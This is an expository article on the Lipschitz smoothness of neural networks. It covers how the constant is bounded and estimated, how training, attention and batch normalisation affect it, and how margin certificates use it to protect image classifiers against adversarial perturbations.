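# Lipschitz smoothness of neural networks and its links to adversarial robustness, generalisation and transfer

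## What does it mean for a network to be smooth?

A neural network is smooth, in the sense that matters for robustness, when nearby inputs always get nearby outputs. The Lipschitz constant measures this as the largest factor by which the network can magnify a difference between two inputs, so a smooth network has a small constant. During the 2010s, several groups of researchers connected a small constant with adversarial robustness (tiny changes to the input can't fool the network), generalisation (it does about as well on new data as on its training data) and transfer (what it has learned carries over to other networks and tasks).

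### Layers, features, scores and loss

Take a network that sorts images. An image reaches it as a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour, and the list then passes through a chain of layers. In the plainest design a layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets, and then applies a simple non-linear function to each entry. The usual choice for that function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, describe such a chain as matrix steps with a non-linear step between each pair. With two layers it reads

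$$f(x) = M_2\,\rho(M_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ the offsets, and $\rho$ the non-linear function. A deeper network repeats the pattern. Convolutional networks, long the standard kind for images, follow much the same pattern with more structure in the matrices.

The numbers that come out of a middle layer are the network's features for that image. The last layer gives one score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. A loss function turns the scores and the correct label into a single number for how badly the network did. In classification this is commonly the log-loss,

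$$\ell(g, y) = -g_y + \log \sum_{c} e^{g_c},$$

where $g_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $y$ is the correct class. With scores of 2 and 0 in a two-class problem, the loss is about 0.13 if the first class is correct and about 2.13 if the second is. Training changes the weights in many small steps so as to bring down the average loss over a set of labelled examples.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

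$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for every pair of inputs } x, x'.$$

If $L$ is 5, a change of size 0.1 in the input moves the output by at most 0.5. The condition is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century mathematician who used it to determine when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

Here $f$ can be the map from an image to its features, its scores or its loss. If the scores are smooth, the loss is smooth too. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) notes that the log-loss changes by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the Euclidean change in the scores. The predicted class has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it jumps from one label to another when an input crosses a decision boundary. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains, a "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose scores are Lipschitz.

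According to Brau and colleagues, every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. The size of this constant depends on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying the last layer's weights and offsets by ten makes the constant, every score and every margin ten times larger, but changes no predictions. Two networks are therefore hard to compare by their constants alone unless their scores have similar scales.

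The constant defined above is global, meaning that it covers all pairs of inputs, including arrays of pixels that don't look like anything. The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity over a small region around one input, and it can be far smaller. For example, the slope of $x^2$ is about 2 near 1 and about 20 near 10. Each small region has its own finite constant, but the slope grows without limit, so no single $L$ works for the whole line.

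The double bars in the definition stand for a norm, which is a way to measure the size of a change. The Euclidean norm, or 2-norm, is ordinary length. The maximum norm is the largest absolute change in any single entry, and the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If every pixel of a 28 by 28 image (784 pixels) is brightened by 0.1, the change has size 0.1 in the maximum norm, 2.8 in the Euclidean norm and 78.4 in the 1-norm. If only one pixel is brightened by 0.1, the change has size 0.1 in all three. A network with a Euclidean constant of 1 can therefore shift its output by up to 2.8 when every pixel changes, but by at most 0.1 when only one does, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1 in either case. A Lipschitz constant is close to meaningless without a stated norm, and the input and output can use different norms. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and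 O'Riordan, 2026) writes $K_{p\to q}$ for a constant that measures the input in the $p$-norm and the output in the $q$-norm.

### The constant and the Jacobian

For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant on an interval is the steepest slope. The counterpart of the slope for a network is its Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Close to a point $x$, a small change $\delta$ in the input changes the output by about $J(x)\delta$. How long can $J(x)\delta$ be, compared with $\delta$? The answer is the spectral norm of $J(x)$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector in Euclidean length. On a convex domain, which is one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches:

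$$L = \sup_{x} \|J(x)\|_2 .$$

The Lipschitz constant is at most the supremum of the Jacobian norm, because the change in output between $x$ and $x'$ is the sum of the small changes along the straight line joining them. Each small step is stretched by at most the supremum, so the total change is at most the supremum times the distance. The constant is also at least the supremum, because at a point where the Jacobian norm is at or near its supremum, a tiny step in the direction the Jacobian stretches most changes the output by about the supremum times the length of the step.

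The straight walk between two points has to stay inside the domain, which convexity guarantees. Without convexity, a bounded slope is not enough. Consider a flat ring with a cut through it on one side, and let $f$ be the angle around the ring, measured from one edge of the cut. If the inner radius is 1, the slope of $f$ never exceeds 1. But two points on opposite sides of the cut can be arbitrarily close while their angles differ by almost a full turn, so no finite $L$ works. For networks the condition is usually harmless, because the set of all arrays with pixel values between 0 and 1 is a box, which is convex. The set of photographs is not convex, because the midpoint of two photographs is a double exposure.

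A network with ReLU activations has kinks where the derivative does not exist. These kinks take up no volume in the input space, so the supremum of the Jacobian's norm can leave them out. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) point out in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* that the network is exactly linear between the kinks, up to an offset. The Jacobian is therefore constant on each linear piece, and the global Lipschitz constant is its largest spectral norm over all the pieces. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result from the Euclidean norm to every $p$-norm.

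### A linear example

The simplest case is one matrix with no kinks. Let a map on the plane stretch the first axis by 3 and shrink the second by half:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The linear map $A$ turns a difference of $(a, b)$ between two inputs into a difference of $(3a, 0.5b)$. Inputs that differ by $(1, 0)$ therefore end up 3 apart, and inputs that differ by $(0, 1)$ end up 0.5 apart. A difference of $(0.6, 0.8)$, which also has length 1, becomes $(1.8, 0.4)$, with a length of about 1.84. No difference of length 1 can become longer than 3, because its squared length after the map is $9a^2 + 0.25b^2 \le 9(a^2 + b^2) = 9$. The Lipschitz constant of $A$ is therefore 3, which is also its spectral norm. The Jacobian of a linear map is the matrix itself at every point, so the local Lipschitz constant is also 3 everywhere.

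The map's constant of 3 reflects only its most sensitive direction, so it doesn't show that the map halves differences along another axis. A small constant also doesn't guarantee that different inputs stay apart. A map that sends every input to the same point has a constant of 0, and no function is smoother by this measure.

The example also shows that the constant depends on the norm. In the maximum norm, as Cisse and colleagues set out, the constant of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute entries in any row, which for $A$ is again 3. If we rotate the plane by 45 degrees before applying $A$, the Euclidean constant remains 3, because a rotation preserves Euclidean length. But the first row of the combined matrix has two entries of size $3/\sqrt{2}$, so the constant in the maximum norm rises to about 4.24.

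### Two other meanings of "smooth"

Lipschitz smoothness is separate from having derivatives of every order, which is what mathematicians often mean by "smooth". The function $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 although it has no derivative at zero, while $\sin(100x)$ has derivatives of every order and a Lipschitz constant of 100. In *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) consider differentiability a poor guide to how a model should behave, in part because it is a very local property. They favour the Lipschitz condition because it holds across the whole space and leaves the choice of distances open.

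Smoothness is also confused with flatness in the weights. People who study training often look for "flat" solutions, where slightly altering the weights, with the inputs held fixed, does not raise the loss much. The Lipschitz constant instead measures how sensitive the output is to the input, with the weights held fixed. For example, the two-weight network $f(x) = b \cdot a \cdot x$ computes $f(x) = x$ both when $a = b = 1$ and when $a = 100$ and $b = 0.01$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 in both cases. But the second network is far more sensitive to its weights, because adding 0.01 to $b$ raises its slope from 1 to 2, while the same change raises the first network's slope from 1 to only 1.01.

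### Attacks, generalisation and transfer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues called the resulting inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a correctly classified image to a chosen wrong class. They found a change that people could hardly see for every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. Cisse and colleagues use a slightly different definition that is easier to use in proofs. They fix a norm and a maximum size $\epsilon$, then take the change within that limit that raises the loss most.

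Adversarial training is the common defence. Each training step searches for perturbations that raise the current network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. In principle this minimises the worst loss within the budget, but the search for the worst perturbation is only approximate, so Brau and colleagues stress that the method has no guarantee.

The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. It can also be measured as a difference in error rates. One small network that Szegedy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits misclassified none of its training images and 1.64% of the test images. A linear classifier with very heavy regularisation (a strong penalty on large weights) misclassified 21.2% of the training images and 20% of the test images. Its gap is zero or slightly negative, but it is a much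 worse classifier. A small gap is useful only when the training loss is also low.

Transfer learning uses a network trained on one dataset to help with a different but related one. The most familiar form is fine-tuning, which starts from the weights of a network trained on a large dataset and continues training on a small one. The new network has to keep the old design so that the weights fit. Distillation avoids this restriction by training a second network, the student, to match the outputs or features of the first, the teacher. In classic distillation, both networks are trained on the same data. Srinivas and Fleuret combined distillation with transfer learning. Their teacher was a 34-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and their student was a 9-layer network of another design, trained to recognise 67 kinds of scene from about 6,000 images.

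### One constant, three claims

Researchers had linked robustness to generalisation before adversarial examples attracted interest. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, bounded the generalisation gap for any learning algorithm whose loss on a test example stays close to its loss on a similar training example. Three years later, Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of an image classifier. They observed that small bounds rule out adversarial examples but large bounds do not imply that any exist, and suggested in passing that penalising the bounds might improve generalisation. Cisse and colleagues made the connection explicit in 2017, when they used the same constant, which they write as $\Lambda_p$, in their bound on the adversarial loss and in their version of Xu and Mannor's bound.

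The link to transfer dates from 2018, when Srinivas and Fleuret used an inequality about distillation to predict that smooth teachers which place source and target images close together in feature space should do well in transfer learning. They noted that others had already related smoothness to adversarial robustness and to generalisation. Their remark takes up a few sentences in a paper about matching Jacobians between teacher and student, and the link to transfer has not become as common a claim as the other two. Luo and colleagues, in a 2026 survey, list robustness, generalisation and the dynamics of optimisation as what Lipschitz continuity governs, and *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) also gives adversarial examples and generalisation as reasons to study the constant.

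The overall claim is that a network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input is linked to robustness, generalisation and transfer. If two networks fit their training data equally well and their scores have the same scale, the one with the smaller constant should degrade less under attack by an adversary with a given budget, have a smaller gap between training loss and expected loss on new data, and be a better teacher for a student learning a related task.

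## How smooth are trained networks?

Nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a network of practical size, so researchers derive an upper bound from the weights and a lower bound from the network's behaviour on data. For a large image classifier, the two bounds can differ by forty orders of magnitude, so a reported "Lipschitz constant" is hard to interpret without knowing which bound it is.

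### Why the exact constant is out of reach

A two-layer ReLU network shows where the difficulty lies. At a given input, each hidden unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. If $D(x)$ is the diagonal matrix that holds these ones and zeros, the Jacobian is

$$J(x) = M_2\,D(x)\,M_1,$$

and the Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this product over all the on-off patterns that some input can produce. A hundred hidden units allow up to $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$. The NP-hardness proof of Scaman and Virmaux makes it very unlikely that a shortcut exists for every network. They also proposed an approximate method, SeqLip, but it doesn't get far either. When Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, ran it on small networks, it finished within three seconds if each layer had ten units and exceeded a ten-minute limit if each had 20.

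### The product of the layer norms

The simplest upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices. This bound holds because the Jacobian is a product of weight matrices and on-off matrices, the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and an on-off matrix has norm at most 1. Convolutions are linear maps, so they have spectral norms too. A residual block, which adds its input $x$ to the output $g(x)$ of some inner layers, contributes a factor of one plus the bound for $g$.

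This product is accurate only if every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layers have already stretched most. Consider two layers with a ReLU between them:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But the first coordinate grows tenfold, passes through the ReLU and shrinks tenfold, while the second coordinate shrinks and then grows back. The network therefore only replaces negative inputs with zero, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. If we stack ten such pairs with a ReLU between them, the product reaches $10^{20}$ and the constant is still 1. If both matrices were $M_1$, the bound of 100 would be exact.

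Slack also arises when units are never on together. The network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two weight matrices each have norm $\sqrt 2$, so the product of their norms is 2. The slope could reach 2 only if both units were on at once, which doesn't happen for any input.

### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programs

Much of the slack disappears if one analyses the layers jointly. The standard method is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. For a two-layer network it works as follows. Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$, and let $\Delta v = M_1 \Delta x$ be the difference just before the ReLU and $\Delta z$ the difference just after it. Between any two points the ReLU has an average slope between 0 and 1, so every hidden unit $i$ satisfies

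$$\Delta z_i\,(\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i) \ge 0.$$

Now suppose we find a number $F > 0$ and non-negative multipliers $\lambda_i$ such that, for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$,

$$\|\Delta x\|^2 - F\,\|M_2 \Delta z\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta z_i\,(\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i).$$

For differences that the network can produce, the right-hand side is never negative, so the squared change in the output is at most $\|\Delta x\|^2 / F$ and the Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\sqrt F$. Finding the largest such $F$ is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Standard solvers work when the matrix is not too large.

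For the diagonal layers above, the multipliers $0.02$ and $200$ allow $F = 1$, so the method recovers the true constant. A faster variant uses one multiplier for all units in a layer, and its best bound on the same example is about 50. Both versions leave the bound for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ at 2, because the inequalities treat each unit separately and cannot exclude the case where both are on.

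Xu and Sivaranjani compared such bounds on networks with random weights, five inputs and two outputs, in which each layer had a spectral norm between 0.8 and 2.5. Their own method bounds the local constant, here over a ball of radius 1 around one input. With 40 units per layer, they obtained these values:

| Layers | Product of norms | LipSDP (global) | ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate variant (local) |
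|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.3 | 3.77 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 1.95 | 2.07 |
| 15 | 1,209 | 3.91 | 6.21 |
| 20 | 5,187 | 3.19 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 24,404 | 2.11 | 1.32 |

The product grows a thousandfold with depth while the LipSDP bound barely changes, so nearly all of that growth is looseness in the product bound. LipSDP takes more computing time, though. It needed about 98 seconds for the 25-layer network in the table and 417 seconds for one with 60 units per layer, and trained image classifiers are far larger than either.

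### Local estimates

ECLipsE-Gen-Local splits the large program into one small problem per layer, so its running time grows only linearly with depth. It also makes use of the fact that many units cannot switch within a small region. At each layer, it bounds the interval that a unit's input can cover as the network's input ranges over the ball. The ReLU has slope 1 throughout if this interval is entirely positive and slope 0 if it is entirely negative. Only units whose interval contains zero keep the full range of slopes. Solving layer by layer loses some accuracy, so the local bound in the table is sometimes looser than the global bound, even though the true local constant can never exceed the true global constant.

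Local Lipschitz bounds can be far tighter than global ones. For a random network with 30 layers of 128 units, the product of norms was about $3 \times 10^{10}$, while the gradient norm at the centre of the region, a lower bound on the local constant, was 0.0015. As Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the region's radius from 5 to 1/3125, their certified bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the gradient norm. The bound from the most accurate variant dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25. For this network, a global bound is almost uninformative about how the function behaves near that input.

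Xu and Sivaranjani also compared two trained networks, both with three hidden layers of 128 units and at least 98% test accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One was trained normally and the other with a Jacobian-norm penalty, which shrinks the network's Jacobian during training. Averaged over 20 sampled inputs, the local bound was smaller for the penalised network at every radius from 1/2 down to 1/256. The penalised network also failed less often under attacks of the same size. The comparison covers only one network of each kind. It also doesn't put their scores on a common scale, so part of the difference in the bounds could come from smaller scores, though the failure rates don't depend on that scale. The same local bounds can also certify individual predictions, as the next section explains.

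### Lower bounds from data

The Jacobian norm at any input is a lower bound on the global Lipschitz constant, so one can evaluate it at many inputs and keep the largest value. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) does this at the training examples and also computes the product of layer norms. The ratio of output distance to input distance for a pair of training examples also gives a lower bound, but a weaker one. For one small network late in training, the largest ratio was 8.8 and the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4.

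Khromov and Singh checked how far the data-based bound lies below the true Lipschitz constant in a toy problem with two input dimensions and 45 training points in three classes. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over a dense grid of a million points, while the product bound was 389.1. The function was steepest near the decision boundaries, which passed close to training points.

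The space of images is too large to cover with a grid, so larger networks were tested on inputs that seemed likely to have larger Jacobian norms. Averaging pairs of the thousand ImageNet images with the highest Jacobian norms in ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, shifted the distribution of norms upwards by less than a factor of two. Adversarial perturbations of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changed the Lipschitz bound by less than 7% in either direction across six convolutional networks.

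These checks support the lower bound as an estimate of what Khromov and Singh call the effective Lipschitz constant, the supremum over the data and their surroundings. They cannot rule out a steep spot that no sample hit, so the estimate can't replace an upper bound in a guarantee. Computing it for ImageNet requires about 1.2 million Jacobians of 1,000 by 150,528 entries each, which takes nearly as much computation as training the network. A random subset of 200,000 images reduces the computation. For ResNet18, it gave an average of 249, about 10.5% below the value of roughly 279 for the full training set.

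### How the constant changes during training

Training makes networks much less smooth. Khromov and Singh trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small dataset with 40 numbers per example. With 256 hidden units, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound grew 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound grew 10-fold.

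The same trend appeared for ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet. Its product bound was already about $10^{27}$ before training and ended some 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. After the 60th of 90 passes through the data, the lower bound was still growing roughly with the square root of the number of passes, while the product bound grew roughly with the seventh power of that number. The product bound alone is therefore a poor guide to how fast the network's Lipschitz constant changes during training.

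Some growth is unavoidable, because a freshly initialised network gives nearly the same scores to everything and needs steeper slopes to separate similar images of different classes. Larger scores also account for some of the growth, because they keep lowering the log-loss on correctly classified examples. They don't explain all of it, since Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared error, which pulls the scores towards fixed targets.

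Among convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rose from 148 at width 5 to 756 at width 10, then fell to 106 at width 40 (one network at each width). The peak lies near the point where the number of weights matches the number of training examples. A network of that size has barely enough capacity to fit the data and may need a function that changes sharply. A wider network can fit the data in many ways and tends to learn a smoother function. The test loss follows a similar curve, discussed in a later section.

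In trained fully connected networks, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant increased with depth from two hidden layers onwards. At initialisation it decreased with depth, so the initial weights are a poor guide to the trained network's smoothness. Training on more examples also raised the bound, while weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) lowered it.

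Wrong labels make the target function rougher. Khromov and Singh shuffled a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that the network's Lipschitz constant increased for as long as the network could still fit them, then fell. When all the labels are shuffled, they carry no information about the images, so the best prediction is the same for every image, and a function with the same output everywhere has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

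### Attention and normalisation

The product of layer norms requires every layer to have a finite constant, and dot-product self-attention has none on unbounded inputs. A self-attention layer receives a set of vectors called tokens, which for an image represent its patches. It replaces each token by a weighted average of all of them, with weights that depend on dot products between tokens. In the simplest case, where tokens are single numbers and all learned weights equal 1, the output for the first token is

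$$y_1 = \sum_j p_j x_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{x_1 x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_1 x_k}}.$$

Let the tokens be $0$, $c$ and $-c$. All three weights are then 1/3 and the output is 0. If $x_1$ increases slightly, the average shifts towards $c$, and the derivative of $y_1$ with respect to $x_1$ is

$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac13 + \frac{2c^2}{3}.$$

The second term is the variance of the tokens. The derivative is 67 for $c = 10$ and about 6,667 for $c = 100$, and it grows without bound as $c$ increases, so the attention layer has no global constant $L$ to put into the product. Khromov and Singh, who credit the general result to Kim and colleagues (2020), therefore report only lower bounds for their vision transformers. On actual images, a vision transformer still has a finite constant as long as its normalisation layers never divide by zero, because pixel values lie in a bounded range and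 the derivatives stay finite there.

Batch normalisation, which is popular because it stabilises training, rescales each feature by its size across the examples in a batch, usually after subtracting the mean. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that batch normalisation can make the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth. This can happen even if every weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves all lengths, and even without ReLUs. The input in their theorem is the whole batch, written as a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature.

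A batch of two examples with two features is enough to see the mechanism. Let the feature columns be $(1, 0)$ and $(1, \delta)$ for a tiny $\delta$. A rotation by about 37 degrees forms two new columns, 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second, and 0.8 times the second minus 0.6 times the first:

$$(1.4,\; 0.6\,\delta) \quad\text{and}\quad (0.2,\; 0.8\,\delta).$$

Normalisation divides the two columns by their lengths, about 1.4 and 0.2, and leaves approximately $(1, 0.43\,\delta)$ and $(1, 4\,\delta)$. The gap between the columns has grown from $\delta$ to about $3.57\,\delta$, although the rotation stretched nothing. While the gap remains small, each further layer with the same rotation multiplies it by 3.57, so ten layers multiply it by about 340,000. Two almost identical batches therefore move apart exponentially with depth. If $\delta$ is exactly zero, the columns stay equal at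 every layer.

The general proof also pairs a batch whose columns are linearly dependent with a very close batch whose columns are linearly independent. Rotation and rescaling can never remove the dependence in the first batch, but well-chosen weights steadily separate the columns of the second.

The theorem shows that such weights exist, but not that training finds them. In a numerical test by Soleymani and colleagues, specially constructed pairs separated exponentially with depth, but the median and even the 95th percentile separation over random nearby pairs stayed almost flat. In addition, a classifier in use normally applies stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics, so each normalisation layer is a fixed linear rescaling plus an offset, which is how Khromov and Singh treat it in their product bound. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that bounded weights imply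 a smooth network, and it shows that random sampling can miss the worst directions entirely, but it does not estimate the Lipschitz constant of any trained classifier.

### Does training favour smooth functions?

Many different sets of weights can fit the same training set, and the training algorithm might tend to find those that give a smooth function. In *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Ying (2021) argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this. SGD computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and its learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size.

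Their argument starts from stability. If the loss near a minimum looks like $\tfrac12 h w^2$ along some weight $w$, one step of plain gradient descent turns $w$ into $(1 - \eta h)\,w$. For $h$ above $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last, so the algorithm cannot settle there. Now take a network with a single output that fits all $n$ training targets exactly under squared error. The curvature along a weight $w_j$ is then the average squared derivative of the output with respect to that weight, and a stable minimum must satisfy

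$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \left(\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial w_j}\right)^2 \le \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

Ma and Ying derive similar limits on higher powers of these derivatives, which also become stricter as the batch gets smaller.

This is a statement about flatness in the weights. The first layer connects it to smoothness in the input, because there the weight matrix $W_1$ multiplies the input directly. Let $g$ be the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the product $W_1 x$. The gradient with respect to $W_1$ is $g x^{\top}$, with size $\|g\|\,\|x\|$, and the gradient with respect to $x$ is $W_1^{\top} g$. Therefore

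$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|.$$

If a network's output changes little when its first-layer weights change, it must also change little when its input changes, provided that $W_1$ is not too large and $x$ not too small. For the two-weight network $f(x) = b \cdot a \cdot x$ from the first section, both sides of the bound equal $|ab|$. The example also shows why the bound must include the norm of $W_1$, since shrinking $b$ and enlarging $a$ to compensate makes $f$ insensitive to $a$ without changing the function. Ma and Ying found that this norm stayed moderate in practice. In a network trained on images of clothing, it rose from about 1.0 to 2.3 and then levelled off.

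Together the two steps bound the root-mean-square input gradient over the training set by $\sqrt{2w/\eta}$ times $\|W_1\|$ divided by the length of the shortest input, where $w$ is now the number of weights. This bound is numerically weak, since the square root alone is about 4,500 for a million weights and a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$. The versions with higher powers depend less on $w$, but they measure the gradient in other norms, and converting back to Euclidean length introduces a dependence on the input dimension.

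More fundamentally, the bound applies only at the training points. The argument so far doesn't rule out a network shaped like a staircase, with each training point in the middle of a flat step and steep rises in between. To cover the area around each training point, Ma and Ying use the fact that a small change in $x$ has the same effect on $W_1 x$ as a suitable small change in $W_1$. They then assume that the gradient with respect to the weights doesn't grow too much when the weights move slightly, which extends the smoothness to a small ball around each training point. But this assumption rules out sharp changes next to the training points, which is much of what one would want to prove, and it doesn't follow from stability alone.

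Their experiments support the direction of the effect. For a fully connected network and for VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, gradient sizes with respect to weights and inputs were strongly correlated across solutions. Larger learning rates and smaller batches tended to reduce both.

Khromov and Singh found that training increased even the average Jacobian norm at the training points. This rules out the idea that SGD keeps a network as smooth as it was at initialisation, but it is compatible with Ma and Ying's narrower claim, which compares possible end points of training with each other. A network can become much steeper during training and still have limited steepness at the end.

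The choice of optimiser is more informative, because it changes the trained network while the data and architecture stay the same. When Khromov and Singh replaced SGD with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the Lipschitz bounds became much larger, even when they compared each network at the end of its own training. The weights had also moved much further from their starting values. Any tendency for training to produce smooth functions therefore depends on the algorithm and its settings, and a network can fit its training data well without being smooth.

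## Does a small Lipschitz constant protect against adversarial perturbations?

A small Lipschitz constant protects a prediction if the margin is large relative to the constant. No perturbation below a computable size can then change the predicted class. This guarantee is easy to prove, but it is hard to make useful because that size is close to zero for an ordinary network. Researchers have therefore spent a decade designing networks whose constant is small and known.

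### A bound on the adversarial loss

Let $\Lambda$ be the Lipschitz constant of the network $g$ from input to scores, and $\lambda$ the constant of the loss with respect to the scores, with all sizes in the same norm. An adversary may replace the input $x$ by any $\tilde x$ within distance $\epsilon$. Applying the Lipschitz condition to the loss and then to the network gives

$$|\ell(g(\tilde x), y) - \ell(g(x), y)| \;\le\; \lambda\,\|g(\tilde x) - g(x)\| \;\le\; \lambda \Lambda\,\|\tilde x - x\| \;\le\; \lambda\Lambda\epsilon.$$

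This holds for every $\tilde x$ within reach, including the worst one. Let $R$ be the expected loss on unmodified inputs and $R_{\text{adv}}$ the expected loss when the adversary perturbs every input as harmfully as possible. Averaging over examples then gives the inequality of Cisse and colleagues:

$$R_{\text{adv}} \le R + \lambda\Lambda\epsilon.$$

For the log-loss in the Euclidean norm, $\lambda$ is at most $\sqrt2$. If $\Lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the adversary can add at most 0.14 to the expected loss. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found a lower bound on $\Lambda$ of about 279, so with the same $\epsilon$, even the exact value of $\Lambda$ would allow an increase of at least 39. Guessing uniformly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of only 6.9, so the inequality provides no useful guarantee for such a network.

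A large $\Lambda$ doesn't prove that an attack will succeed, since the network may be steepest far from the data or in a direction that doesn't favour a wrong class. A small $\Lambda$ isn't enough to make a classifier good, because dividing all scores by ten cuts the term $\lambda\Lambda\epsilon$ to a tenth but usually raises the ordinary loss $R$ of an accurate and confident network. Determining whether a prediction can change requires comparing $\Lambda$ with the margin.

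### The margin certificate

Suppose the network predicts the correct class $y$ with margin $M$, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes each score $g_c$ by $\Delta_c$. Another class $j$ can catch up with $y$ only if the gap between their scores, which is at least $M$, closes completely. In the Euclidean norm this requires

$$M \;\le\; \Delta_j - \Delta_y \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\sqrt{\Delta_j^2 + \Delta_y^2} \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\Lambda\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

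No perturbation shorter than

$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,\Lambda}$$

can therefore change the prediction. The factor $\sqrt2$ reflects the most economical way to close a gap, which is to lower one score and raise the other by the same amount. Brau and colleagues state the result for every $p$-norm. In the maximum norm the factor is 2, because one score can fall by the full amount while another rises by it.

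A prediction's protection depends on the ratio of its margin to the Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$. Suppose the margin is 0.6 and $\Lambda = 1$. The smallest change in the scores that closes the gap lowers the top score by 0.3 and raises its rival by 0.3. This change has length 0.42, so the input must also move by at least 0.42. If all the scores are multiplied by ten, the margin becomes 6 and $\Lambda$ becomes 10, but the radius is still 0.42. With two classes, the log-loss on this example falls from 0.44 to 0.002, although the network is exactly as easy to fool as before.

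Brau and colleagues illustrate this with two networks and one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2 on the photograph, but a perturbation of about 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a margin of only 0.34, but this gives a certified radius of about 0.24, so an attacker has to perturb the photograph more than three times as much.

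A local Lipschitz constant also works if the perturbation stays inside the region it covers. If $\Lambda_\rho$ is a bound for the ball of radius $\rho$ around the input, the certified radius is the smaller of $\rho$ and $M/(\sqrt2\,\Lambda_\rho)$. Suppose a network's global bound is 100 and its bound within distance 0.1 of some input is 2. For a margin of 0.6, the global bound gives a certified radius of 0.004. The local formula gives 0.21, but the bound of 2 holds only within distance 0.1, so the certified radius is 0.1.

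The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and it can be far below the true distance. If the available bound on $\Lambda$ is $10^{40}$ times too large, as the product of layer norms may be for ResNet50, the radius is $10^{40}$ times too small. A network can therefore resist attacks well and still have no useful certificate. Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong, the same calculation proves that it stays wrong throughout the ball. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\epsilon$.

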